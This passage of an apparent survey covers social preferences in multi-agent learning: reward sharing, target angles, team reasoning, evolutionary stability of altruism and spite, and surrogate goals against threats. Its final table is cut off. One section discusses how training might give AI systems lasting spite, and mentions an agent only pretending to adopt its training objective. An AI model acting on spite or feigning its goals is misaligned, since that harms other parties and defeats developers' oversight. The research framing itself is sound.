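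In Clean Up, the game about apples and a polluted river, the agents could keep between 25% and 29% of their reward, so another agent's apple had to count for about two fifths to a half as much as the agent's own. In Commons Harvest, where a patch of apples dies if the agents pick it bare, they could keep between 29% and 33%, so another agent's apple had to count for about a third to two fifths as much. New agents trained at these estimated levels did better than agents with a fully shared reward, likely because fully shared rewards are hard to learn from. *SocialJax* (2025), which presents a set of test games for learning agents, also describes this problem.

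### Target angles in uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues used a different transformation in 2020. They borrowed the concept of social value orientation, which describes how a person likes to divide outcomes between themselves and others, and expressed it as an angle. The current division has the angle

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

which is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and its utility is

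U = r − w · |θ* − θ|

where r is its own reward and w is the strength of the preference. The angle uses rewards smoothed over recent steps, since a single step says little about who is ahead.

A target angle can have very different effects from a weighted sum. Suppose an agent in the original Prisoner's Dilemma loses p for being 45° off its target. With a target of 45°, it gets 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 4 − p for defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 1. Against a defector, it gets −p for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects however large p is. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because it gives both agents the same payoff, as mutual cooperation does, and so carries no penalty. With a target of 90°, cooperation is dominant once p is above 1.

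McKee and colleagues tested their agents in Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, another game in which overpicked patches of apples never recover. In both games, agents could also give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played together in each 1,000-step episode. Each game had 12 uniform populations, in which all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°, and 80 mixed populations, in which the targets had a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the average total reward and, in brackets, a measure of equality that is 1 when all agents receive the same reward.

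| Population | Target angle | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed | 15° on average | 553 (0.90) | 0 (0.34) |
| Mixed | 30° on average | 659 (0.94) | 2 (0.40) |
| Mixed | 45° on average | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed | 60° on average | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
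| Mixed | 75° on average | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Uniform populations of altruists produced a lot but divided it very unequally. Somebody has to take the reward even when every agent wants the others to have it, so a few agents specialised in taking it while the rest worked for them. Psychologists had noticed a similar problem in two-player games, where an altruist is often better matched with a selfish partner than with another altruist.

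Because totals can hide such inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared median rewards. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones; in Clean Up, it was 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. Within two successful mixed populations, agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in a patch, stayed farther from others, cleaned more, and started cleaning while there were still apples to eat.

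McKee and colleagues attribute the higher medians to diversity, but the mixed and uniform populations they compared also differed in average target. They trained no uniform population at 75°, where the mixed populations did best. The two kinds share only one average, 45°, where the mixed populations produced slightly more in HarvestPatch and neither kind produced much in Clean Up. Among the mixed populations, more variation went with slightly higher medians in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but the researchers found no significant effect of this kind in Clean Up.

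In later work, the case for diversity looks weaker and more dependent on the game. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) replaced the target angle with a weighted sum, cos θ times the agent's own reward plus sin θ times the others' average, which has the same effect as a λ of tan θ. They trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in versions of three two-player games, then trained a selfish agent to do well against them and tested it with unfamiliar partners.

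In Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays best but only if both players cooperate, this selfish agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. It scored 0.876 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an agent trained against selfish partners scored 0.856. It scored lower than that agent in Chicken (0.696 to 0.745) and in the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.738 to 0.777). This Prisoner's Dilemma was the version with a payoff of 5 for exploitation, in which cooperation becomes dominant at about 34°. As one would expect, the four partners learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the other player did. The best reply to either is to defect, so the selfish agent never learned to deal with partners that return cooperation.

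Target angles also cause problems when agents have different payoffs. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents to pick apples, giving five of them 0.5 per apple and the other five 1.5. If two agents of different types pick the same number of apples, the poorer one sees an angle of about 72°, 27° above a target of 45°. It can lower the angle by firing a beam that removes the richer agent from the game for 25 steps. Both types fired equally often, but the richer agents spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the poorer ones were aiming at them.

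Demir and colleagues removed this gap with several changes. The most important rescales each agent's smoothed reward so that its lowest value so far becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This avoids having to find a common scale for the raw payoffs, but it also involves a judgement about fairness. In one of their examples, a prisoner with an earlier conviction gets five extra years in every outcome. After rescaling, the two prisoners' payoffs are identical, so an agent that cares about equality would ignore the five years. This makes sense if the aim is to tell who is cooperating, but less so if it is to help whoever is worse off.

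### When an agent cannot see what others receive

These methods all give an agent access to other agents' rewards. So does *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which combines altruism with a preference for fairness. A simulator can supply these rewards, but competing companies have little reason to share them. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) therefore had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it saw and did. The agent then applied the same model to what another agent saw and did, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

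One test was Escape Room, where three of five agents have to lose 1 point each to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to pull it. Some versions of the new method reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

In Clean Up, agents that saw the others' true rewards and wanted the average to be high collected the most apples, 1,530, but two of the five did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that estimated rewards and disliked being either ahead or behind collected about 12% less, and each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. They also did better than agents that had the same dislike of inequality but saw the true rewards. That may be because they also took into account how promising each agent's position was, which the agents they were compared with did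 not, so a cleaner who was about to have apples to eat did not look poor to them.

In Commons Harvest, the best version of the method collected twice as many apples in total as selfish agents did, but agents with access to the true rewards collected more. Almost all of the extra apples went to one agent.

The method still needs a lot of information. During training, each agent sees everything the others see and do. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to part of the map, the inequality-averse agents stopped cooperating because they misjudged how promising the others' positions were. The agents also assume that others value things as they do. In one test, two of the five agents received a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. The method still divided rewards more evenly than the true-reward methods did, but the two agents that valued apples more did not get noticeably more of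 them under any method.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, deal with an agent that knows even less about the others, perhaps not even how many there are. The agent has a probability distribution P over value functions V, where V(s) is the total future reward that somebody could expect if the world were left in state s. When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra reward:

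α₁ · (own reward) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s)

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count, and γ is the discount factor.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world where agents build boxes in a workshop with only one key. An agent with an α₂ of 0 took the key when it left, so the next agent could not get in. With a small positive α₂, it put the key back on its way out. With a large α₂, it also brought in extra wood and a hammer for the next agent, although that agent could have fetched them with the same or less effort. The total reward was therefore highest at intermediate values of α₂.

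In another experiment, both agents were present at once and the considerate agent received a share of the other's expected reward at each step. With an α₁ of 1, the results were:

| α₂ | Considerate agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow the same rule as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Returning the key lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile when α₂ is above 1/90. Letting the other agent use the key first lowers the agent's own payoff by a further 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile when α₂ is above 1. Any α₂ between 1/90 and 1 gets the key returned, so the designer does not need a precise estimate of the other agent's payoffs. Precision matters when one agent's loss is close to the other's gain.

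The sum in the formula can also be replaced. A cautious agent can use the lowest V(s) that it considers possible, and one designed only to avoid harm can ignore any improvement on the starting state. In one example, an agent has to decide where to leave a doll for others who will enter from different sides. With the original formula, it leaves the doll close to most of them. The cautious version minimises the longest walk, and the harm-avoiding version leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

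Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions, and they note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. The extra reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish its task, because the penalty for the state it leaves behind applies only when it stops. They prove that this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and finishing is always possible.

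In these experiments the other agents follow fixed policies, so the results do not cover two considerate agents that learn together. If both had an α₂ above 1, each would want the other to use the key first. A further complication is that each agent might care about the other's utility, which already includes its concern for the first agent. With u₁ = r₁ + λu₂ and u₂ = r₂ + λu₁, substitution gives

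u₁ = (r₁ + λr₂) / (1 − λ²)

For λ between 0 and 1, this expresses the same preferences as the simple weighted sum. At λ = 1, the equations have no solution unless the raw payoffs add up to zero. Defining social preferences over raw payoffs avoids this circularity.

### Team reasoning

Some economists and philosophers, including Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, argue that caring about other people's payoffs cannot explain all cooperation. Their main example is Hi-Lo, a game in which two players each choose High or Low. Each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise. People generally choose High, which seems obviously right. But (Low, Low) is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to choose Low does best by choosing Low too.

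Altruism does not help, because the players' payoffs are always equal and adding λ times the other player's payoff only multiplies every payoff by 1 + λ. If that factor is positive, (Low, Low) remains an equilibrium, and if it is negative, High becomes a bad reply to High. A dislike of inequality changes nothing, because no outcome is unequal. A wish to return kindness also changes nothing, because at (Low, Low) each player is already giving the other the highest payoff possible given the other's choice.

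Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found that making just one learning agent care about its partners' rewards can make a group more likely to reach the good outcome, and can raise that agent's own long-run payoff. In Madhushani and colleagues' version of Stag Hunt, both players get 4 if they cooperate, a defector always gets 2, and a lone cooperator gets 0. A selfish player should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above 1/2. If the player weights the other's payoff equally with its own (λ = 1), this threshold falls to 1/4, because the player now counts the loss its defection would cause a cooperator. In Hi-Lo, a player should choose High if the probability that the other does so is above 1/3, and no positive λ changes this.

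According to Bacharach and Sugden, people solve Hi-Lo by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Each player finds the best combination of actions for the team and then does their part. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) defines a team-reasoning equilibrium as a combination of strategies that maximises a team utility function. On this view, team reasoning changes who is making the decision, and no payoff transformation can reproduce that.

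One reply is that a less familiar payoff transformation can. Suppose a player cares about its own payoff, with weight γ, and about the best team result that its own action still allows, with weight δ. (The γ here is not a discount factor.) If the team result in Hi-Lo is the payoff that both players receive, High allows a team result of 2 and Low allows at most 1, so the player's utilities are:

| Own choice | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
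|---|---|---|
| High | 2γ + 2δ | 2δ |
| Low | δ | γ + δ |

If δ is greater than γ, High is better whatever the other player does, and (High, High) is the only equilibrium. The same transformation can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the team result is the sum of the payoffs, cooperating allows a team result of up to 6 and defecting allows at most 4, so cooperation is dominant when 2δ is greater than γ. More generally, when γ is 0 and δ is positive, the transformation gives the same actions as team reasoning if all the players belong to one team and that team has a single best combination of actions.

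The reply works as a claim about behaviour, but it makes utility depend on more than what everyone receives. If the players choose differently, both get 0, but the one who chose High has a utility of 2δ and the one who chose Low has a utility of δ. Someone also has to supply the team's ranking of outcomes, and defenders of team reasoning can argue that forming this ranking already requires thinking as a team.

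With such a utility, an agent whose δ is greater than γ chooses High even when it is certain that its partner will choose Low, and its principal then gets 0 instead of 1. The transformation is therefore safest when the designer has good reason to think that the other agents reason the same way.

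## When selection produces utilities that differ from payoffs

In the previous section, a designer chose how much an agent would care about others. Selection can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose agents in a population have different utilities, and those with higher raw payoffs survive longer or attract more imitators. The utilities that spread are then the ones whose agents earn high raw payoffs, and these utilities can differ from the raw payoff itself.

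Economists study this process with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, selection acts on utilities rather than on strategies, as it does in ordinary evolutionary game theory, and each agent plays the strategy that best serves its utility. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys this research and examines when selection favours egoists, meaning agents whose utility is their own raw payoff.

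Selection depends only on the payoffs agents receive, so it works even if nobody writes them down. But predicting which utilities will spread requires knowing something about the game.

### Altruism and spite in one game

The standard example is a game that Bester and Güth analysed in 1998. Two players each choose a number, a₁ or a₂, and player i receives

u_i = a_i(k·a_j + m − a_i)

where m is positive and k measures how one player's action affects the other. With k = −1, the players could be two firms that sell the same product, whose price falls by one for every unit that either firm sells. With a positive k, they could be firms whose products people use together, so that each gains when the other sells more.

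Player i acts on the utility u_i + α_i·u_j, the weighted sum from the previous section with α in place of λ. The player's best action is the one at which a small change no longer raises this utility:

m − 2a_i + k(1 + α_i)·a_j = 0

If both players have the same α, they choose the same action, which is

a = m / (2 − k(1 + α))

An α is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has it, a rare mutant with a different α gets a lower raw payoff. To find the stable value, consider a mutant that meets an ordinary member of the population. When the mutant raises its action by one unit, the other player responds by changing its own action by k(1 + α)/2. This response changes the mutant's raw payoff by k·a₁ times that amount, so the action that would earn the mutant most satisfies

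k·a₂ + m − 2a₁ + k·a₁·k(1 + α)/2 = 0

A player with altruism α actually chooses the action at which k·a₂ + m − 2a₁ + α·k·a₂ = 0. If everyone has the stable α, the two actions are equal and both conditions hold. This requires α = k(1 + α)/2, which gives

α = k / (2 − k)

With m = 1, the results for k = 0.5 and k = −1 are:

| k | α of players 1 and 2 | Actions | Raw payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.444, 0.444 |
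| 0.5 | 1/3, 0 | 0.727, 0.682 | 0.446, 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.750, 0.750 | 0.469, 0.469 |
| −1 | 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.111, 0.111 |
| −1 | −1/3, 0 | 0.400, 0.300 | 0.120, 0.090 |
| −1 | −1/3, −1/3 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.094, 0.094 |

When k is 0.5, a rare altruist among egoists gets 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 that egoists get from each other. The egoist it meets gains even more, but such meetings are too rare to noticeably raise the average egoist's payoff. Altruism therefore spreads until everyone has an α of 1/3 and gets 0.469. An egoist that appears then gets only 0.465, so egoism can't return. Selection doesn't lead to full altruism, because if everyone had an α of 1, each would get 0.5, but a mutant with an α of 1/3 would get 0.52.

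When k is −1, the same process makes everyone worse off. A spiteful player among egoists gets 0.12 instead of 0.111, so spite spreads, and each player ends up with 0.094. A single player who went back to egoism would get even less, 0.09.

### A known preference as a commitment

The spiteful player gains because its opponent knows about the spite. The egoist expects the spiteful player to act aggressively whatever happens, so it cuts its own action from 0.333 to 0.3. An altruist with k = 0.5 gains similarly, because its opponent expects a high action and raises its own. In both cases the preference is a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe the agent will carry out. A designer could also create a commitment deliberately by adding a goal, as with the surrogate goals in the next section.

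Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why this advantage is so common. Distorting an agent's utility affects its payoff directly, because the agent no longer plays its best reply, and indirectly, because others change what they do. When the distortion is small, the direct effect is negligible because payoffs are nearly flat around the best reply, but the indirect effect need not be. In a companion paper, they showed that in almost every game, almost every kind of distortion raises the agent's payoff when applied in some amount.

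They also studied whether a population would reach the stable utility. Under conditions that this game meets for k between −1 and 1, a population that starts with every type in some range converges on a single type.

Selection can also distort agents' beliefs about their own actions, even if they don't care about other people's payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues considered egoists who misjudge m, the return on their own actions. Selection favours optimists, who overestimate m, whether k is positive or negative. With m = 1, the population comes to believe that m is about 1.09 if k is 0.5, and about 1.05 if k is −0.5. An optimist acts more than it should. Its opponent responds by acting more if k is positive and less if k is negative, and either response helps the optimist. If an agent acts more than an egoist who knows m would, an observer therefore can't tell from this alone whether the agent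 has unusual preferences or mistaken beliefs.

Selection can also produce a lasting mixture of utilities. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 while the dove gets 0. Egoists play hawk two thirds of the time against each other, and average 0.67. Suppose a new agent has a utility that makes hawk its best choice against anyone. Egoists who recognise this agent play dove, so it gets 4 against them. Such agents spread until they make up 10/13 of the population, at which point both types average 0.15.

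Altruists can use the same mechanism to reward one another. In Salahshour and Couzin's model (*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, 2025), an agent gives weight δ to the other player's payoff and 1 − δ to its own. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might give 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 4.5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. By their formulas, an agent with δ between 0.1 and 0.2 would then want to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. An agent with δ below 0.1 would always defect, so it would get only 1 from such a partner. In their simulations, with a payoff of 5 for exploitation, cooperation evolved once the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeded 4. However, they assumed that agents know each other's δ perfectly, and they did not allow negative values of δ, so spite could not evolve.

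### Hidden preferences, fixed actions and secret handshakes

If nobody can see an agent's preferences, the commitment disappears. Suppose k is −1 and a spiteful mutant meets an egoist that takes it for another egoist. The egoist still chooses 0.333, while the mutant chooses 0.389 and gets 0.108, which is less than the 0.111 it would get as an egoist. Alger and Weibull report the general result that egoism is stable against any type that behaves differently if preferences are private, the population is very large and agents meet at random.

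Others may not need to recognise an agent's preferences every time, though. In this example, the spiteful mutant gains 0.009 when its opponent recognises it and loses 0.003 when its opponent doesn't, so it gains on average if opponents recognise it in more than about 26% of meetings. Milder spite would be advantageous at lower recognition rates, because the direct loss from spite shrinks faster than the benefit.

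Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn about each other from behaviour, but this gives them a reason to mislead each other. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent's objective can influence its partner even when the partner knows nothing about that objective. The paper compares selfish learners, which adopt a new strategy if it raises their own payoff, with learners that try to raise the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are about equal and otherwise try to reduce the difference.

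In one game, cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of 100,000 runs. When one learner used the other rule instead, most pairs cooperated. Starting from mutual defection, that learner occasionally tried cooperating and eventually found a strategy that rewarded its partner for cooperating. The selfish partner then learned to cooperate because doing so raised its own payoff. The other rule regularly invaded selfish populations when learning rules changed much more slowly than strategies, but selfish learning did better when both changed at similar speeds. A learner using the other rule also needs to know both players' payoffs, which a selfish learner does not.

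Another objection is that some agents might ignore other agents' preferences even when they can see them. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) adds players that always choose the same action. If k is −1, a player that always chooses 0.333 does not change its action when it meets a spiteful opponent. The spiteful opponent gets 0.108 against it, while players with this fixed action get 0.111 from each other, so spiteful players cannot invade a population of them.

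A spiteful population is just as hard to beat, but a player that always chooses 0.375 does equally well in it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that when fixed actions are allowed, no strategy in games of this kind is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. Several are neutrally stable, meaning no rare mutant does better but some may do equally well. These include the fixed action of the ordinary equilibrium and the other-regarding preferences that were stable when fixed actions were not allowed.

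Mutants with a "secret handshake" can also invade the spiteful population. They choose 0.375 against everyone else but 0.25 against each other. They get the usual 0.094 from the rest of the population and 0.125 from each other, so they do better on average and spread. In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved for games with finitely many actions that stable populations must be efficient if preferences are visible and every utility function is possible. A mutant that is indifferent between all outcomes can always play this role, since any action is a best reply for it. The efficiency requirement would rule out spite in the example with k = −1. It would also rule out an α of 1/3 in the example with k = 0.5, because two full altruists get more.

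### One utility function for many games

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that these alternatives look attractive only because the models leave out the effort of learning and using a strategy. In a single game, accounting for this effort counts against other-regarding preferences, because an agent that maximises a utility has to work out a reply to each opponent, unlike an agent with a fixed action. They prove that if working out replies reduces an agent's payoff even slightly through the effort involved, the fixed action of the ordinary equilibrium becomes the only stable strategy.

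The comparison can change when there are many games, because an agent with fixed actions needs a suitable action for each game, while an agent with a utility can use the same α in all of them. In the model, each distinct action carries a penalty of ε_P. A utility maximiser incurs ε_P once, for its α, plus ε_R for working out its replies. If ε_P is 0.002 and ε_R is 0.00001, the total penalty is 0.004 for an agent with two actions and 0.00201 for a utility maximiser.

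The drawback of this saving is that one α has to serve different games. If k is 0.5 in one game and −0.5 in another, the stable values of α for the separate games are 1/3 and −1/5. An agent with a separate action for each game can fit its behaviour to both, so other-regarding preferences are stable only if ε_P is larger than the benefit of this better fit.

DiGiovanni and colleagues could not solve this model exactly, so they simulated it with two games at a time. Each population had ten agents and evolved for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. They set m to 1 and ε_R to 0.00001.

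In the first experiment, the agents spent half their time in a game with almost no externality (k = 0.001), while k in the other game ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. With an ε_P of 0.001, nearly all the populations ended up with a single α. Its sign depended on the sign of k, and its magnitude grew with the magnitude of k. For k between −0.1 and 0.1, α stayed close to zero. At k = −0.01, the two games were so similar that the agents settled on one fixed action for both, whatever the value of ε_P.

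The second experiment varied how often each game occurred. When games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 were equally common, the agents became mildly altruistic. When one game had a k of −0.75 and the other a k of 0.05, the agents became spiteful even if the first made up only about a tenth of their games, and making it more common changed α little. Similarly, a small share of strongly positive games produced altruism. A few highly competitive situations could therefore shape how agents behave in all the others.

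Other-regarding preferences did not always benefit the population. When k was 0.5 in one game and −0.5 in the other, an ε_P of 0.0015 was enough for them to take over, whatever the mix of games. Compared with the other values of ε_P tested, this one gave the highest total payoffs when at most 70% of games had the negative k, but near the lowest when 90% did.

The experiments show that penalties of this kind can restore altruism and spite, but not that real penalties are large enough to do so. DiGiovanni and colleagues chose ε_P to be roughly the smallest value that reliably had this effect. It was small compared with the payoffs, but 100 to 200 times as large as ε_R. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops the ability to optimise once, whereas it has to learn each special rule separately and recognise when to use it.

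Complexity penalties also weaken the secret handshake. A mutant that uses it has to recognise its own kind and treat them differently from everyone else, which should carry a larger penalty than a fixed action or an ordinary utility. The mutant incurs this penalty in every meeting but gains only when it meets another mutant, which is rare at first. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in a single game, such mutants cannot invade a population that plays the ordinary equilibrium action. They only conjecture that a large enough penalty would protect other-regarding preferences when there are several games.

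### When like meets like

Agents can evolve to be something other than egoists even if nobody sees anyone's preferences, provided that similar agents tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent with the utility

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is its raw payoff from playing x against y. The second term is the payoff it would get if the other player did the same as it does. The "degree of morality" κ is 0 for an egoist and 1 for an agent that does what would be best if everybody did it.

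They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the stable κ equals the probability that a rare mutant meets another mutant. This probability is 0 when agents meet at random, and 1/2 when siblings interact and one of them has inherited a rare trait. When the probability is positive, a mutant's payoff depends partly on how well its strategy does against itself, which the second term measures.

In the externality game, agents with a κ of 1/2 choose the same actions as altruists with an α of 1/2. When k = 0.5, each gets 0.48, compared with 0.444 for egoists. When k = −1, each gets 0.122, compared with 0.111 for egoists. The sign of k no longer determines whether the population gains or loses, and spite does not evolve.

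This kind of morality generally differs from altruism because the agent thinks about strategies, not who receives what. In Hi-Lo, the agent's utilities match those of the team-based transformation in the previous section, and it always chooses High if κ is above 1/2.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* shows that when agents choose their partners, neither egoists nor agents that maximise the sum of raw payoffs prevail in every game, and that a weighted mixture of the two motives may also fail to sustain efficient behaviour.

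### Could training select for spite?

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that their results might apply to reinforcement learning, which selects policies by reward much as evolution selects by fitness. Developers often penalise complex policies, and neural networks may be biased towards simple functions even without a penalty. Agents that train together might therefore acquire one other-regarding utility instead of many special rules. The simulations involved no neural networks, so this is a conjecture.

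*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers what would follow if that utility were spiteful. It calls an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, the agent wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This includes a taste for revenge and hostility towards a particular group. A spiteful agent may lose less utility from conflict than other agents do. For example, if a fight reduces an agent's payoff by 2 and its opponent's by 4, an agent with an α of −1/2 is indifferent to fighting. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect advanced agents to preserve the ones they have, so spite acquired in training could last.

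They describe several ways training might select for spite. One is the commitment effect, in which other agents give way because they believe the agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict. This depends on other agents having some idea of the agent's preferences.

Spite can also directly help an agent get selected if developers choose the agent that does best relative to the others. In the externality game with k = 0.5, a spiteful player with an α of −1/3 gets 0.437 against an egoist, which is less than the 0.444 it would get as an egoist. But its opponent gets only 0.425, so the spiteful player scores higher. Selecting for the higher score in each match would therefore favour spite in this game, even though selecting for absolute payoffs favours altruism.

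An agent may also learn spite from people. If it imitates someone who retaliates even when it brings no benefit, a desire to harm wrongdoers would fit the training data well. Macé and colleagues point to experiments in which people take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Negotiators also often overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss.

Finally, a useful tendency to punish might generalise badly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a defection forever, as in grim trigger. If nobody defects, the agents never punish, so training does not select for milder punishment. Wanting to punish may also be easier to learn than working out when punishment is useful.

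Most of the changes to training that Macé and colleagues propose follow from these mechanisms:

- Give agents some reward for benefiting others.
- Select agents by their absolute performance instead of their rank.
- Search for inputs that provoke conflict, and penalise spiteful responses to them.
- Replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, unless a safety method such as debate between AI systems requires them.
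- Remove environments like Chicken, or the externality game with a negative k, in which more effort by one player makes the other's effort less worthwhile.
- Tell human demonstrators how to behave in situations with several parties, and filter out examples that would teach spite.

This would require a test for spite. Developers may want an agent to punish others to deter them, and such an agent can look much like one that enjoys doing harm. Macé and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning behind an agent's punishments, but say that both the concept of spite and the tests for it need more work. Developers would also need evidence that the changes don't make their systems much less capable.

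Other agents may also take advantage of an agent they know to be less spiteful. In the externality game with k = −1, for example, if only one player gives up its spite, that player gets less and its spiteful opponent gets more. An AI system that shares human values could likewise get worse deals from a ruthless competitor.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small. Competitors may not know enough about an agent's training to tell how spiteful it is, or may already have committed to a course of action. These changes are also most likely to matter when developers have failed to give an AI system the goals they wanted, and people then have less reason to protect its bargaining position. They consider reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm. But spite is also less useful as a commitment if competitors can't see an agent's preferences, so training is less likely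 to select for it for that reason, though the other mechanisms don't depend on visibility.

This work is all conceptual, and Macé and colleagues report no experiments on trained systems. They are also unsure whether developers could influence the goals of a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong. If an agent's final goals develop from motives it acquires early, developers would have to predict which motives a given kind of training produces and what goals those motives become. If its goals depend only on the training objective and on what neural networks learn most easily, a less competitive objective might help, but only if the agent adopts that objective instead of pretending to. Macé and colleagues would abandon the approach if changes to training had no predictable effect on an agent's final goals.

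## Surrogate goals: adding a goal so that threats miss what matters

Making an agent less spiteful does not protect it from other agents' threats. Suppose a rival tells Bob's agent that it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. The rival wants the advertisements only to pressure Bob. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses customers and the rival loses $100.

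A surrogate goal is a goal that a designer adds to an agent so that others aim their threats at something the principal does not care about. Bob could design his agent to treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the rival spending $100 on attack advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn money, and is as likely as before to get its way. If the agent refuses, the rival burns $100 and Bob loses nothing. Bob deliberately gives the agent a utility that counts the burned money as a harm, although his own raw payoff does not.

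According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. The name comes from Baumann's 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which gives the example of a person who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She adopts a strong wish that nobody create a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still hand over her money, because she now finds the sphere horrendous. Extortion can therefore still work against an agent with a surrogate goal, but if the agent refuses and the other side carries out its threat, the principal isn't harmed.

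### The threat game

Clifton's research agenda works through a game between a target and a threatener. Giving in costs the target 5 and brings the threatener 5. Carrying out a threat against the target's true goal costs the target 10 and the threatener 2. The surrogate goal adds the middle column (the target's raw payoff comes first):

| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | No threat |
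|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Refuse** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in. In the other, the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse. If each player plays its preferred equilibrium, the threatener makes a threat, the target refuses, and they get −10 and −2.

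With the middle column, the target's agent gets a utility of −10 if the threatener carries out a surrogate threat, just as it does for a real one, but the target itself loses nothing. The threatener also loses slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat, 1.9 instead of 2. The surrogate threat is therefore never worse for the threatener than a threat against the true goal and is sometimes better, so a rational threatener chooses it.

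If the agent refuses with probability q, the target's expected loss under threat falls from 5 + 5q to 5 − 5q, and the threatener's expected gain rises from 5 − 7q to 5 − 6.9q.

| Probability of refusal | Target's loss, true goal | Target's loss, surrogate | Threatener's gain, true goal | Threatener's gain, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.30 | 4.31 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
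| 0.7 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

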